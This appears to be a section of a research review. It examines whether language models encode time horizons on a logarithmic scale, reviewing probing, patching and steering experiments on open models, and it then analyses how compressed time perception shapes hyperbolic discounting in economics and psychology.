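No experiment so far shows that the compressed representation drives the model's choices. Researchers have changed what language models choose by pushing the models' activations along a direction that separates short horizons from long ones, so the models do seem to use something related to time horizon. But these interventions only move a model between "short" and "long", so they can't distinguish a logarithmic scale from a linear one or from a simple ordering, all of which place short horizons before long ones.

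A model may not use a horizon in its choices even if a probe can read that horizon from its activations. In Cacioli's test with numbers, shifting activations at the Llama layer with the clearest logarithmic geometry changed the answer little more than a random shift did.

### Moving one coordinate

Gupta and Shenk ran two kinds of patch at every layer. The full patch replaced the whole activation for a short-horizon sentence with the one from its long-horizon version. The directional patch changed only the activation's position along one direction. If $\hat d$ is a vector of length 1 that points from the average short-horizon activation to the average long-horizon one, the patched activation is

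$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{short}} + \big[(h_{\text{long}} - h_{\text{short}})\cdot \hat d\,\big]\,\hat d$$

The directional patch leaves every component orthogonal to $\hat d$ unchanged. Dividing its effect by the full patch's effect gives the fraction of the full effect that this one direction can reproduce.

They report how this share changes with depth but give no overall figure. In Pythia-12B and Gemma2-2B, it fell steadily towards the output (correlations with depth were between −0.86 and −1.00). In Qwen3-8B, it rose when the prompts stated a horizon, and several other models showed little trend. The direction can still matter where its share falls. In all four Qwen models, the directional patch had a larger effect in later layers, but the full patch also carried over more unrelated content, such as the wording of the time phrase.

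In Llama-3.1-8B, the directional patch did almost nothing. It changed the model's output by a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of around $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$ in the other models. The full patch had an ordinary effect in Llama. Gupta and Shenk think that either Llama stores the horizon along a different direction or their run had a scaling error, and they want to repeat it. The size of the gap makes an error more likely. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so Llama's output changed as if the patch had been at least 300 times weaker than in the other models. Even a patch along an irrelevant direction would usually do more than that. If the result is real, Llama doesn't use its logarithmic spacing, even though its ten horizons fitted a logarithm better than those of any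 other model except Qwen3-14B.

The patches provide little evidence about the logarithmic scale in any of the models. Gupta and Shenk measured the spacing of horizons along the probe's weights, but they patched along the difference between two averages, which can be a different direction. They also measured changes in next-token probabilities, and a statement that a household should save money this afternoon doesn't require the model to choose anything.

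Their steering test has a similar limitation, because they measured the result with the final-layer probe. As they gradually pushed activations from short to long, the probe's probability of "long" followed a logistic curve almost perfectly, with a median R² of 0.99999. But the probe uses a logistic function to convert position into probability, so any steady movement along its direction would produce that curve.

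### Heads that encode the horizon and heads that affect the output

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Gupta and Shenk ranked the heads by how accurately a probe could read the horizon from their output, and again by how much the model's output changed when they patched each head. With stated horizons, the two top-ten lists shared no heads in six of the seven models and one head in Qwen3-1.7B. With inferred horizons, the largest overlap was three heads, in Gemma.

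Two random lists of ten heads would usually have none in common. On average, they would share 0.06 heads in Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads, and about half a head in Gemma, which has 208. The lack of overlap therefore suggests that the two rankings are nearly unrelated, not that heads which encode the horizon are especially unlikely to affect the output. Across all heads, the correlations between the two kinds of score were weak but positive, from 0.04 to 0.31.

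The ranking by probe accuracy also separates heads that score almost the same. A probe on the median head could tell short horizons from long ones with 93% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model, so the best heads could beat it by only a few points. When a probe can read the horizon almost anywhere in the network, its accuracy is a poor guide to where the model uses that information.

A larger share of feed-forward parts than attention heads seems to matter. When Gupta and Shenk patched components one at a time, 72% to 100% of the feed-forward parts in the Qwen, Llama and Pythia models had an effect above the threshold they set. For attention heads, the share was below 10% in the Qwen and Llama models and 27% in Pythia. But because most feed-forward parts pass the threshold, it doesn't show which of them matter most.

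### From a stated horizon to a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. Many prompts also set a time horizon as a deadline.

To find the components responsible, the researchers combined probes, gradient-based estimates of each component's influence, and activation patching on 71 pairs of prompts. These methods all pointed to layers 17 to 35. That is a broad range, covering 19 of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0.

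The attention part of layer 24 is a more specific candidate. Replacing its output with the output from the other prompt in a pair moved the model's preference about 56% of the way towards that prompt's preference. No other attention part moved it by more than half. The reverse patch, which restored the original output in the other run, had a much smaller effect, so layer 24 seems to depend on other components.

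The same attention part also stood out when the model had to label goals as short-term or long-term. It may process time horizons, or it may only help to produce one of two answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do not settle which.

Their main patching experiments also contrasted prompts that stated a horizon with prompts that didn't, so some of the effect may come from stating any horizon, whatever its length. They therefore analysed 57 pairs in which both prompts stated a horizon and ten in which neither did. When both prompts stated one, patching the feed-forward parts had a strong effect, spreading the next-token probabilities over the equivalent of about four tokens. When neither did, the equivalent was 1.4 tokens, and the clearest effect came from patching attention in layers 21 and 22. This suggests that the feed-forward parts mainly process the stated horizon.

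Those 57 pairs could have helped test whether the spacing is logarithmic, because on a logarithmic scale the effect of a patch should depend on the ratio between the two horizons. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues pooled the pairs instead of sorting them by that ratio.

They also traced how the representation changes shortly before the model answers. They applied PCA to activations from 4,588 prompts, with horizons from seconds to centuries. The horizons were in order at each position they plotted within the prompt, but the order was reversed at some positions. Its direction became stable only at the end of the user's message.

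The next step takes place over four tokens that are the same in every prompt: a marker that closes the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens the next message, and the word "assistant". At the first token, the activations were ordered by horizon, but prompts that led to long-term and short-term choices overlapped heavily. By the fourth, the two groups had separated. Between these tokens, the attention outputs changed sharply in the middle layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention turns a graded horizon into a preference for either the short-term or the long-term option over these four tokens.

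If they are right, the spacing between horizons might not matter much by the time the model chooses. The task doesn't require it, because a model could tell whether a reward arrives before a deadline from their order alone, though this model often chose incorrectly.

However, the plots may not support the whole account. By the line break after "assistant", the long-term and short-term groups were separable even at layer 0, where a token can draw only on the unprocessed words before it. The separation therefore can't come from a decision the model made in later layers. More likely, it reflects something in the prompt that predicts the choice, such as the stated horizon. The preference could also have been present at the first of the four tokens without appearing in the plots, since PCA shows only the largest sources of variation.

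Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this part of their work descriptive. They calculated rank correlations between position and the logarithm of the horizon, but these can't show whether the spacing is logarithmic or linear, because taking a logarithm doesn't change the ranks.

### Reading at one layer and steering at another

Rios-Sialer and colleagues made their steering vector from the probe at layer 26, which detected temporal preference with 99.2% accuracy. But adding the vector at layer 26, at a strength of 20, raised the score for long-term answers only from 0.17 to 0.40, while adding it at layers 19 to 22 at the same strength raised the score to about 0.7.

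They found the same mismatch in open-ended advice, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Steering towards the short term at layer 19 lowered the average rating by up to 5.7 points, compared with 1.0 at layer 26.

Their explanation is that the model is still forming its preference at layers 19 to 22 and has largely finished by layer 26, when the preference is easy to read but hard to change. The growth of activations through the network may also contribute, because it weakens the relative effect of a fixed-length vector in later layers. Gupta and Shenk measured this growth at 90-fold in the closely related Qwen3-4B. But gradual growth wouldn't easily explain why the improvement in the score shrank by about a quarter between layers 22 and 23. Scaling the vector to the typical activation size at each layer would show how much of the mismatch remains.

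### Changing how much a delay costs

Mráz and Shenk produced the largest changes in choices, in Qwen3-32B. For 400 questions with both a short-term and a long-term answer, they averaged the model's activations over the words of each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to the residual stream while the model answered new questions, at strengths up to 128 towards either the short-term or the long-term answers. The largest vector they added was 36% to 63% as long as a typical activation, which is a large disturbance.

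They first asked the model to choose between new pairs of short-term and long-term answers. Then they offered it sums of money now or after one of 12 delays, from an hour to ten years. The later payment was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one. To estimate the indifference point at each delay, they calculated $A$, the share of the range from 1 to 100, measured on a logarithmic scale, over which the model took the money now. The indifference point, as a multiple of the immediate payment, is then

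$$m^* = 100^{A}$$

A model that took the money now across half of that range would have an indifference point of 10, meaning it would give up $100 now only for at least $1,000 later. The table shows results for the strongest pushes and for no steering. The indifference points are geometric means over the 12 delays.

| Steering strength | Chose the long-term answer (layer 44) | Chose the later payment (layer 40) | Later payment worth $100 now (layer 40) |
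|---|---|---|---|
| −128 (short-term) | 33.7% | 36.3% | $834 |
| 0 | 76.8% | 54.7% | $267 |
| +128 (long-term) | 93.1% | 80.4% | $112 |

The largest differences were at long delays. At ten years, the indifference point was more than 56 times as high with the strongest short-term push as with the strongest long-term push. The true ratio could be higher, because under the short-term push the model always took the money now, so the estimate reached its ceiling of 100. Under the long-term push, less than $180 in ten years was worth $100 now. The median ratio across all 12 delays was 4.9.

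As a control, Mráz and Shenk repeated both tests with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the original direction. These moved the choice between answers by at most 5.6 percentage points, compared with 59.4 for the original direction. In the money task, the short-term push along the original direction made the indifference point between 4.55 and 14.46 times as high as the long-term push did, depending on the layer. With random vectors, the ratio between opposite pushes stayed between 0.39 and 1.69. The changes in choices therefore depend on the direction of the push, not just its size.

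Mráz and Shenk warn, though, that the direction may also carry abstraction or urgency, and a random-vector control can't rule that out. A better control would be a direction built from abstract and concrete answers with the same horizon. They also didn't test whether telling the model to think long-term would have a similar effect.

Steering towards "long" lowered the model's indifference point. If the direction encoded the length of the delay in the offer, steering should have made the model treat ten years as a longer wait. The indifference point should then have risen, assuming the model requires more money for longer waits. The steering seems instead to have made the model discount delayed money less, or use a longer time horizon to evaluate the offer. Either would be a change in valuation, which tells us little about how the model spaces delays.

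Mráz and Shenk also tested the direction on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 180 requests for multi-day travel itineraries, and measured the share of common-sense checks that the itineraries passed. A moderate long-term push increased this share and a short-term push reduced it, but the strongest long-term push also reduced it, perhaps because the text became less coherent. They don't know which checks changed, and very few itineraries met all the requirements under any condition. The trips last only days, so better itineraries don't show that the model gives more weight to consequences decades away. The long-term push might have improved the itineraries just by making the answers less hurried.

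### A count that a model demonstrably uses

For comparison, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) shows in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a graded quantity to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the usual line width, and judge whether the next word will fit.

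Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, or recurring patterns of activity, that track the number of characters in the line of text. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The researchers compare this to the way animals perceive number. The widening alone doesn't establish a logarithmic scale, since they didn't test whether the ranges widen in proportion to the count.

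A linear probe can also fit well when the representation is not a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. They needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation, yet a linear probe predicted the plain count with an R² of 0.985.

They used two interventions to test whether the model relies on this curve. The first removed the part of the activations that contained the curve. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, while its other predictions barely changed.

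Gurnee and colleagues then changed the model's character count directly. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters, the width was 50, and the next word was "aluminum", so the model started a new line. They subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for each of a range of other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions that contained the curve. The same method worked on the model's estimate of how many characters remained. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than a push from "short" to "long", because each replacement stands for a particular count, from which we can predict whether the word should fit.

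The study also shows that a model whose ranges widen can still compare quantities by their difference rather than their ratio. Line breaking depends on the difference between the line width and the current character count, so a line with 45 of 50 characters and a line with 95 of 100 both have room for five more. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, certain attention heads match each count with a slightly larger line width. Each head is most sensitive to a different amount of remaining space, and the sum of their outputs represents the number of characters remaining at roughly even distances, which the model uses to decide whether to break the line.

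A planning model might similarly represent 100 and 110 years close together in one layer and still calculate the ten-year difference in another. But line breaking covers a small range. Gurnee and colleagues considered fewer than 40 remaining characters, so it isn't clear that the same mechanism would work for times ranging from days to centuries.

### Has anyone tested the spacing itself?

Almost no study has both measured how models space time horizons and changed the models' choices. Gupta and Shenk tested the spacing but didn't measure choices. Mráz and Shenk changed choices by steering along a direction, but nobody has checked how horizons are spaced along it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had data on both graded horizons and choices, but tested only the order of the horizons, not their spacing. Together, these results make it likely that a distinction between short and long horizons affects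 what models choose, but none of them isolates the effect of a logarithmic scale.

An intervention can show which scale the model's choices depend on only if each scale predicts a different result. Suppose researchers took the change in activations between "in a decade" and "in fifty years" and added it to a prompt about an outcome in fifty years. If the choices depend on a logarithmic scale, the change multiplies the delay by five, so the model should choose as it would for an outcome in 250 years. If they depend on a linear scale, the change adds 40 years, so the model should choose as it would for an outcome in 90 years. If only the order of Gupta and Shenk's ten phrases matters, the model should choose as it would for "in a century", the next phrase on the list.

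This test would work only if the model normally makes different choices about outcomes in 90 and 250 years. A model that gives both full weight would choose the same way after the intervention, whatever scale it uses.

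## If delays are compressed, how much weight does the far future get?

The weight an agent gives the far future depends on what it does with the compressed delay, so logarithmic compression alone doesn't determine that weight. If the agent discounts the compressed delay exponentially, its discount function is hyperbolic in calendar time, and it usually gives an outcome a century away far more weight than it would if it discounted calendar time exponentially. If it first converts the compressed delay back into years, it can give that outcome any weight, large or small. Noise can raise or lower the weight, depending on whether the agent is unsure about the delay or about the value of the outcome.

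### From compressed delay to a discount function

Takahashi (2005), in *Loss of self-control in intertemporal choice may be attributable to logarithmic time-perception*, proposed that people try to discount exponentially but perceive delays logarithmically. Suppose an agent acts on a felt delay of

$$\tau(t) = \frac{\ln(1+at)}{a}$$

For delays much shorter than $1/a$, the felt delay is almost equal to the real one. For much longer delays it grows logarithmically. If the agent discounts $\tau$ at a constant rate $r$, the weight of an outcome at delay $t$ is

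$$D(t) = e^{-r\tau(t)} = (1+at)^{-r/a} = (1+at)^{-s}, \qquad s = r/a$$

With $s = 1$, this is the simple hyperbola $1/(1+at)$. If $a$ is also 1 per year, an outcome in 10 years gets a weight of 1/11, or 0.091, and an outcome in 100 years gets 1/101, or 0.0099. An exponential curve that gives the same weight at 10 years gives $(1/11)^{10}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, at 100 years.

The size of the gap depends on which exponential curve we choose for comparison.

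| Discount function | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, $a = 1$, $s = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| Exponential, matched at 10 years | 0.79 | 0.091 | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ | $7 \times 10^{-105}$ |
| Exponential, matched at 100 years | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.0099 | $9 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| Compressed, $a = 1$, $s = 0.03$ | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
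| Exponential at 3% a year | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.050 | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ |

If the two kinds of agent give the same weight to outcomes in 100 years, the one that compresses delays gives less weight to everything sooner and more to everything later. So compression concentrates the steepest discounting nearer the present.

The last two rows both start from a discount rate of 3% a year, compounded continuously. Compression raises the weight of an outcome in 100 years from 0.050 (0.052 with yearly compounding) to 0.87. The agent in the top row starts out extremely impatient, with a discount rate of 100% a year.

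The weights also depend on the constant $a$. A scale that is logarithmic from one day upwards, like the one Gupta and Shenk fitted to language models, would have an $a$ of at least about 1 per day. With $a = 1$ per day and $s = 1$, an outcome in 100 years gets a weight of 0.00003. An outcome in 10 years still gets ten times as much, as before, but both now have much less weight relative to the present. We therefore can't work out how an agent would trade long horizons off against today from their spacing alone, even if we knew that it discounted the felt delay.

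*Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions* (Maturo, Cruz Rambaud and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case as $D(t) = e^{-k g(t)}$, where $g$ is any increasing scale of subjective time. The discount rate at delay $t$ is then $k g'(t)$, so it is higher where subjective time advances faster. For the agent in the top row, the rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 9% at 10 years and 1% at 100 years.

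That agent would halve the value of a benefit postponed from today to next year, but would take only 1% off the value of one postponed from year 100 to year 101. An exponential discounter would take off the same percentage in both cases. Heal (2007), in *Discounting*, similarly contrasts a delay from next year to the year after with a delay from year 50 to year 51. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, also connects falling discount rates with the Weber–Fechner law.

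### The whole future

Adding up the weights shows how much the agent cares about long-lasting effects. With $a = 1$ and $s = 1$, the total weight between years $T_1$ and $T_2$ is

$$\int_{T_1}^{T_2} \frac{dt}{1+t} = \ln\frac{1+T_2}{1+T_1}$$

This comes to 1.7 for years 1 to 10, 2.2 for years 10 to 100 and 2.3 for years 100 to 1,000. Every later tenfold stretch also carries about 2.3, so the total grows without limit. If $s$ is below 1, the total is also infinite, and later stretches carry more than earlier ones. With $s = 0.5$, each carries about three times as much as the one before. If $s$ is above 1, the total is finite. With $s = 2$, the first century gets 99% of it.

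When $s = 1$, the total weight is infinite, but it builds up very slowly. A constant benefit that lasts 1,000 years counts as much as 6.9 undiscounted years of it, and one that lasts a million years counts as much as 13.8. An agent with these weights would still give up nearly all of a very long future for a modest gain now.

Economists have often treated an infinite total as a reason to discount more steeply. Heal explains that most undiscounted streams of welfare over an infinite future add up to infinity, so there is no highest total to aim for. Heal's version of logarithmic discounting solves this problem only when its exponent is above 1. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, argues that infinite totals aren't a good reason to discount at all, because we can tell them apart using a richer number system. In the hyperreal numbers, a benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth an infinite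 number $\omega$, and 2 a year is worth $2\omega$. The integral of $1/x$ from 1 to infinity is $\ln \omega$, which is also infinite but much smaller than $\omega$. An agent with $s = 1$ could use such values to compare futures that never end.

Whether the total is finite also depends on whether the compression is exactly logarithmic. If felt delay follows a power law, $g(t) = t^{\beta}$, the discount function is a stretched exponential, and its total is finite for every $\beta$ above 0. But with an exponent near the 0.01 that Cacioli estimated for numbers in language models, the power-law and logarithmic curves could be almost indistinguishable for thousands of years. The total can instead be infinite if the scale saturates, as Gupta and Shenk suspect it does at several centuries. If felt delay stopped growing at 500 years, the agent in the top row of the table would give every later outcome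 the same weight, 0.002.

### Discounting without a discount function

An agent can behave like a hyperbolic discounter without calculating a discount factor. Killeen (2015), in *The Arithmetic of Discounting*, proposes that people judge how good an amount is and how bad the wait is, and subtract one from the other. If both judgements are logarithmic, the score for an amount $A$ at delay $t$ is

$$U = \ln A - s\ln(1+at) = \ln\!\big[A\,(1+at)^{-s}\big]$$

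The option with the highest $U$ also has the highest $A(1+at)^{-s}$, so this agent makes the same choices as one that multiplies each amount by a hyperbolic weight. Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, derives a logarithmic value for amounts from Weber's and Fechner's laws, and language models appear to space plain numbers logarithmically. A network with compressed codes for both amount and delay would therefore need to compute only a weighted difference between them to make these choices. Something in the network would still have to set $s$, the weight of log delay relative to log amount. If $s$ is 0, the network doesn't discount the future, however compressed its code for delay is.

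Compressing amounts can matter more than compressing delays when the stakes are large. Suppose an agent must choose between saving 10 lives now and a million lives in 100 years, using the weights in the top row of the table. If it multiplies the number of lives by the weight, the million lives count as about 9,900 and it easily chooses them. It makes the same choice if it adds the logarithm of the number of lives to the logarithm of the weight, which gives the million lives a score of 13.8 − 4.6 = 9.2 and the ten lives 2.3. But if it multiplies the logarithm of the number of lives by the weight itself, the million lives score 0.14 and the ten lives 2.3, so it saves the ten, mostly because the number of lives has been compressed.

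Killeen's own model uses power functions. With exponents $\alpha$ for the amount and $\beta$ for the delay, an amount $v$ at delay $d$ is worth $(v^{\alpha} - k d^{\beta})^{1/\alpha}$ now. Unlike the logarithmic version, this formula discounts large amounts less steeply than small ones. Killeen compares it with data on sums of up to $100,000 over 20 years, using $\alpha = 0.09$, $\beta = 0.65$ and $k = 0.007$, with time in months. If we extrapolate to 100 years, $100 keeps about 0.1% of its value and a billion dollars keeps 28%. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it shows how an agent could neglect small distant effects and still respond strongly to enormous ones.

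An agent can also undo the compression, as a person can with a logarithmic ruler, by recovering the real delay from the felt one:

$$t = \frac{e^{a\tau}-1}{a}$$

If a network can recover the delay $t$ from its compressed representation, it can apply any discount function to $t$, or none, and the compression doesn't affect the weight given to the far future. People may do something similar, since *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice* (2011) reports that people's discounting becomes exponential when they see a calendar date instead of a length of delay.

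Choices that fit hyperbolic discounting are weak evidence of compressed time, because any falling discount function is exponential on some warped time scale. Maturo and colleagues point out that choices determine only the product $k g(t)$, not the discount rate $k$ and the time scale $g$ separately.

### Noise about the delay

So far each outcome has had one definite felt delay. Suppose instead that an agent discounts at 3% a year and thinks an outcome is equally likely to occur in 50 years or in 200. Its expected weight is

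$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-0.03 \times 50} + e^{-0.03 \times 200}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.223 + 0.002) \approx 0.113$$

An outcome that will certainly occur in 100 years gets a weight of 0.050. Nearly all of the higher weight comes from the chance that the delay is 50 years.

The comparison with 100 years suits a logarithmic scale, on which 100 is halfway between 50 and 200. The ordinary average is 125 years, and an outcome certain to occur then gets a weight of 0.024. Because the exponential discount curve is convex, uncertainty about the delay always raises the expected weight relative to the weight at the ordinary average. Relative to the weight at the logarithmic midpoint, uncertainty lowers the expected weight for short delays and raises it for long ones. For example, an outcome equally likely in 5 or 20 years gets an expected weight of 0.705, which is less than the 0.741 for a certain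 10 years. For small amounts of noise, the effect changes from lowering to raising the weight at $1/r$, or about 33 years at a 3% rate. Constant noise on a logarithmic scale would therefore make this agent give slightly less weight to the next few decades and more to later centuries.

A hyperbolic discounter is less sensitive to this uncertainty. With $a = 1$ and $s = 1$, it gives the 50-or-200-year gamble a weight of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for a delay known to be 100 years. An agent that doesn't discount gives a weight of 1 even when the delay is uncertain.

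These are averages, but an agent acts on its reading of the delay in each decision. Suppose an outcome in 100 years is worth 15 times as much as a benefit now. At a 3% discount rate, the agent should prefer the benefit now, because 15 × 0.050 is only 0.75. If it reads the delay as 50 years half the time and 200 years the other half, it will choose the distant outcome in half of its decisions. These errors make its choices erratic, but someone who looked only at how often it chose the distant outcome might think it was patient.

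### Noise about the value

Noise about how good or bad the outcome will be usually has the opposite effect. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider an agent that doesn't discount at all but can't foresee distant outcomes clearly. It knows that outcomes of a certain kind have an average value $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma_u^2$. When it imagines a particular outcome, it gets an unbiased estimate with noise whose variance grows in proportion to the delay, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$. The best it can do is to shrink this estimate towards the average. Over many such estimates, an outcome whose true value is $u$ will seem to be worth

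$$\mu + D(t)\,(u-\mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ per year, this agent's average estimates match those of a discounter with the curve in the top row of the table. On average, it estimates an outcome in 100 years at 1% of its true value, even though it cares about that outcome fully.

The value falls because the agent shrinks its noisy estimates toward $\mu$. If it took them at face value, its choices would be erratic but its estimates would be right on average. Shrinkage can also raise the value, depending on $\mu$. Gabaix and Laibson show that when typical outcomes are worth 1, an outcome worth 0.5 will seem *better* the further away it is. Their pothole example is more worrying because it suggests that agents may underestimate rare disasters. Drivers approach a pothole that would do 4 units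 of damage, but most potholes do about 1. Because they can't see it clearly, they expect 1.3 units on average, which is less than the 2 units they would lose by swerving, so they drive into it.

This kind of discounting should weaken as the agent gets better at forecasting. With $\alpha = 0.1$ per year, an outcome in 100 years keeps 9% of its value. If the agent averaged ten independent simulations of the outcome, the noise variance would fall to a tenth and the outcome would keep 50%.

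The shape of the curve depends on how fast the noise grows. Gabaix and Laibson show that the discount rate falls with delay whenever the variance of the noise grows linearly or more slowly. If it grew as $\ln(1+t)$, with the same $\alpha = 1$, an outcome in 100 years would keep 18% of its value. The model produces exponential discounting only if the variance grows exponentially, an assumption they call heroic. These results don't require any imprecision about *when* the outcome occurs, so a network could represent time very precisely and still shrink its forecasts for distant years.

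### Is this kind of discounting a mistake?

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that someone who discounts at a changing rate, and always measures delay from the present, may abandon their plans. Suppose that the agent with $a = 1$ and $s = 1$ can produce 100 units of benefit in year 100 or 150 units in year 105. Today these are worth 0.99 and 1.42, so it plans for the larger benefit. In year 100 they are worth 100 and 25, so it takes the smaller one. It changes its mind in year 91, and any resources it put into the original plan before then may be wasted. At a constant 3% a year, the agent would prefer the larger benefit throughout. Berns and colleagues note that any discount function other than an exponential can lead to reversals.

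But a falling discount rate alone doesn't cause these reversals. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* explains that the agent must also keep measuring delay from the current date as time passes. If the agent in the example had fixed its weights by calendar date, with 1/101 for year 100 and 1/106 for year 105, it would have kept to its plan. A compressed scale of "years from now" is always measured from the current date, so discounting based on it will be prone to reversals.

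Gabaix and Laibson's agent also reverses its choices, but for a different reason. As an outcome gets closer, the agent sees it more clearly and revises its estimate. It doesn't want to bind its future self, because it expects to be better informed later. Gabaix and Laibson argue that its apparent impatience isn't evidence of what it values.

Uncertainty about survival can produce the same curve without any reversals. Suppose a benefit might disappear at any time, with a constant probability per year of $\lambda$. If the agent knows $\lambda$, it should discount at $e^{-\lambda t}$. Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that it should discount hyperbolically if $\lambda$ is unknown. With an exponential distribution over $\lambda$ whose mean is $k$, the expected weight is

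$$D(t) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The longer the benefit survives, the safer it looks. In an example on the LessWrong page *time and effort discounting*, hyenas may well steal a carcass in the next ten minutes, but if they have left it alone for a year, they are unlikely to turn up in the ten minutes after that. Once the benefit has survived for $T$ years, the agent expects a hazard of only $k/(1+kT)$. With $k = 1$ in the earlier example, the agent will give the larger benefit a weight of 101/106 at year 100. The larger benefit is then worth 143, compared with 100 for the smaller one, so the agent sticks to its plan.

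The economist Martin Weitzman applied a similar argument to interest rates in 1998. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average weight at 100 years is 0.187, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7%. At 500 years the equivalent rate is 1.1%, and it keeps falling towards 1% because the 5% case contributes almost nothing by then. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) describes a spread of rates that gives an average weight of $[\theta/(\theta+t)]^{\lambda}$, which is Takahashi's curve with $a = 1/\theta$ and $s = \lambda$. A learned agent that averages over many discount factors can get a hyperbola in the same way. When the discounting is already hyperbolic, the equivalent rate doesn't fall all the way to the lowest possible rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) proves that the right rate for the distant future is then the harmonic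 mean of the possible rates, which is 0.18 per year if 0.1 and 1 per year are equally likely. *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* argues that exponential discounting can even be irrational for agents who can't be sure of their own future rates.

Heal offers a more direct defence. If people respond to proportional increases in delay, as they do to proportional increases in loudness, then a society might discount its future at $t^{-K}$, which Heal calls logarithmic discounting. Heal argues that in a democracy people's attitudes to the future should have some influence on policy, but accepts that people may give the future too little weight. These attitudes may also be poor evidence of what people want. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found a similar hyperbolic pattern when people valued immediate payments that had shrunk by 4% a set number of times. This task had a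 correct answer and involved no delay.

The strongest objections are to pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that this was "ethically indefensible" and came from "the weakness of the imagination". Heal says that most economic theorists and philosophers who have written on the question agree that the discount rate for welfare should be zero. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for as much as 37 billion deaths in 500 years. The hyperbola with $a = 1$ and $s = 1$ reduces that to about 250 deaths, which is far less extreme but open to the same objection.

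One good reason to give some distant benefits less weight is that future people may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them. Heal's formula for discounting consumption adds a term for this to the discount rate for welfare. If consumption grows by 2% a year and each 1% of growth lowers the value of an extra dollar by 1.5%, the discount rate for dollars is 3% even when the rate for welfare is zero. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should count such reasons directly, because they are only correlated with time. A distant effect may be less certain, but if we are sure of it, its distance gives us no further reason to discount it.

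By Parfit's standard, discounting the future only because time is compressed would be an error, even if the resulting curve matched one that an uncertain hazard would justify. The two curves would no longer match if the agent learned that the risk of extinction was half what it had thought, because only the curve based on that risk should become flatter.

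## Does compressed time explain how people discount the future?

Compressed time may explain part of how people discount the future, but probably less than the first experiments suggested. In several studies, people judged long delays to be shorter than they were, and adjusting for this brought their discounting closer to exponential. But most of the hyperbolic pattern also appears when people value payments that involve no delay, so much of it seems to come from the difficulty of the calculation.

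*Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting* (Kim and Zauberman, 2009) illustrates the puzzle with answers that the economist Richard Thaler reported in 1981. People wanted an extra $15 to wait three months for a $15 lottery prize, and an extra $45 to wait a year. The prize had to double once for the three-month wait and twice for the one-year wait, which implies annual discount rates of 277% and 139%. If a year felt only twice as long as three months, these people would have been discounting felt time at a constant rate, as Takahashi proposed.

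### How long does a year feel?

In *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009) asked people to imagine a future day and mark how far away it felt on a 180 mm line from "very short" to "very long". In one experiment, different groups judged 3 months, 1 year or 3 years. In another, everyone judged 12 delays from 3 to 36 months. Logarithmic and power curves both fitted the marks better than a straight line did. Discount rates calculated over calendar time fell as the delay grew, but for most delays this decline disappeared when the rates were calculated over felt time.

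A line of fixed length could produce compression by itself, because someone who uses most of it for one year has little left for three. Kim and Zauberman therefore gave 66 students a line that they could extend past the edge of the screen. With time in months, the students' felt delays followed

$$T = 1.05\,t^{0.72}$$

A delay 12 times as long felt about six times as long. This is much milder than logarithmic compression, which would make the gap from 10 to 100 months feel the same as the gap from 1 to 10, when here it still feels about five times as long.

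The same students then said how large a gift certificate they would need at each delay to give up one worth $75 now.

| Delay | Annual discount rate, calendar time | Annual discount rate, felt time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119% | 75% |
| 6 months | 89% | 66% |
| 12 months | 63% | 59% |
| 24 months | 49% | 54% |
| 36 months | 41% | 53% |

The discount rate fell significantly between neighbouring delays in 6 of 11 comparisons when calculated over calendar time, but in only 2 when calculated over felt time. But correcting for felt time would flatten the rates even if felt time had no influence on the students' choices. Over calendar time, the 3-month rate was 2.9 times the 36-month rate. Replacing $t$ with $t^{0.72}$ halves that ratio, no matter who answered the questions about money.

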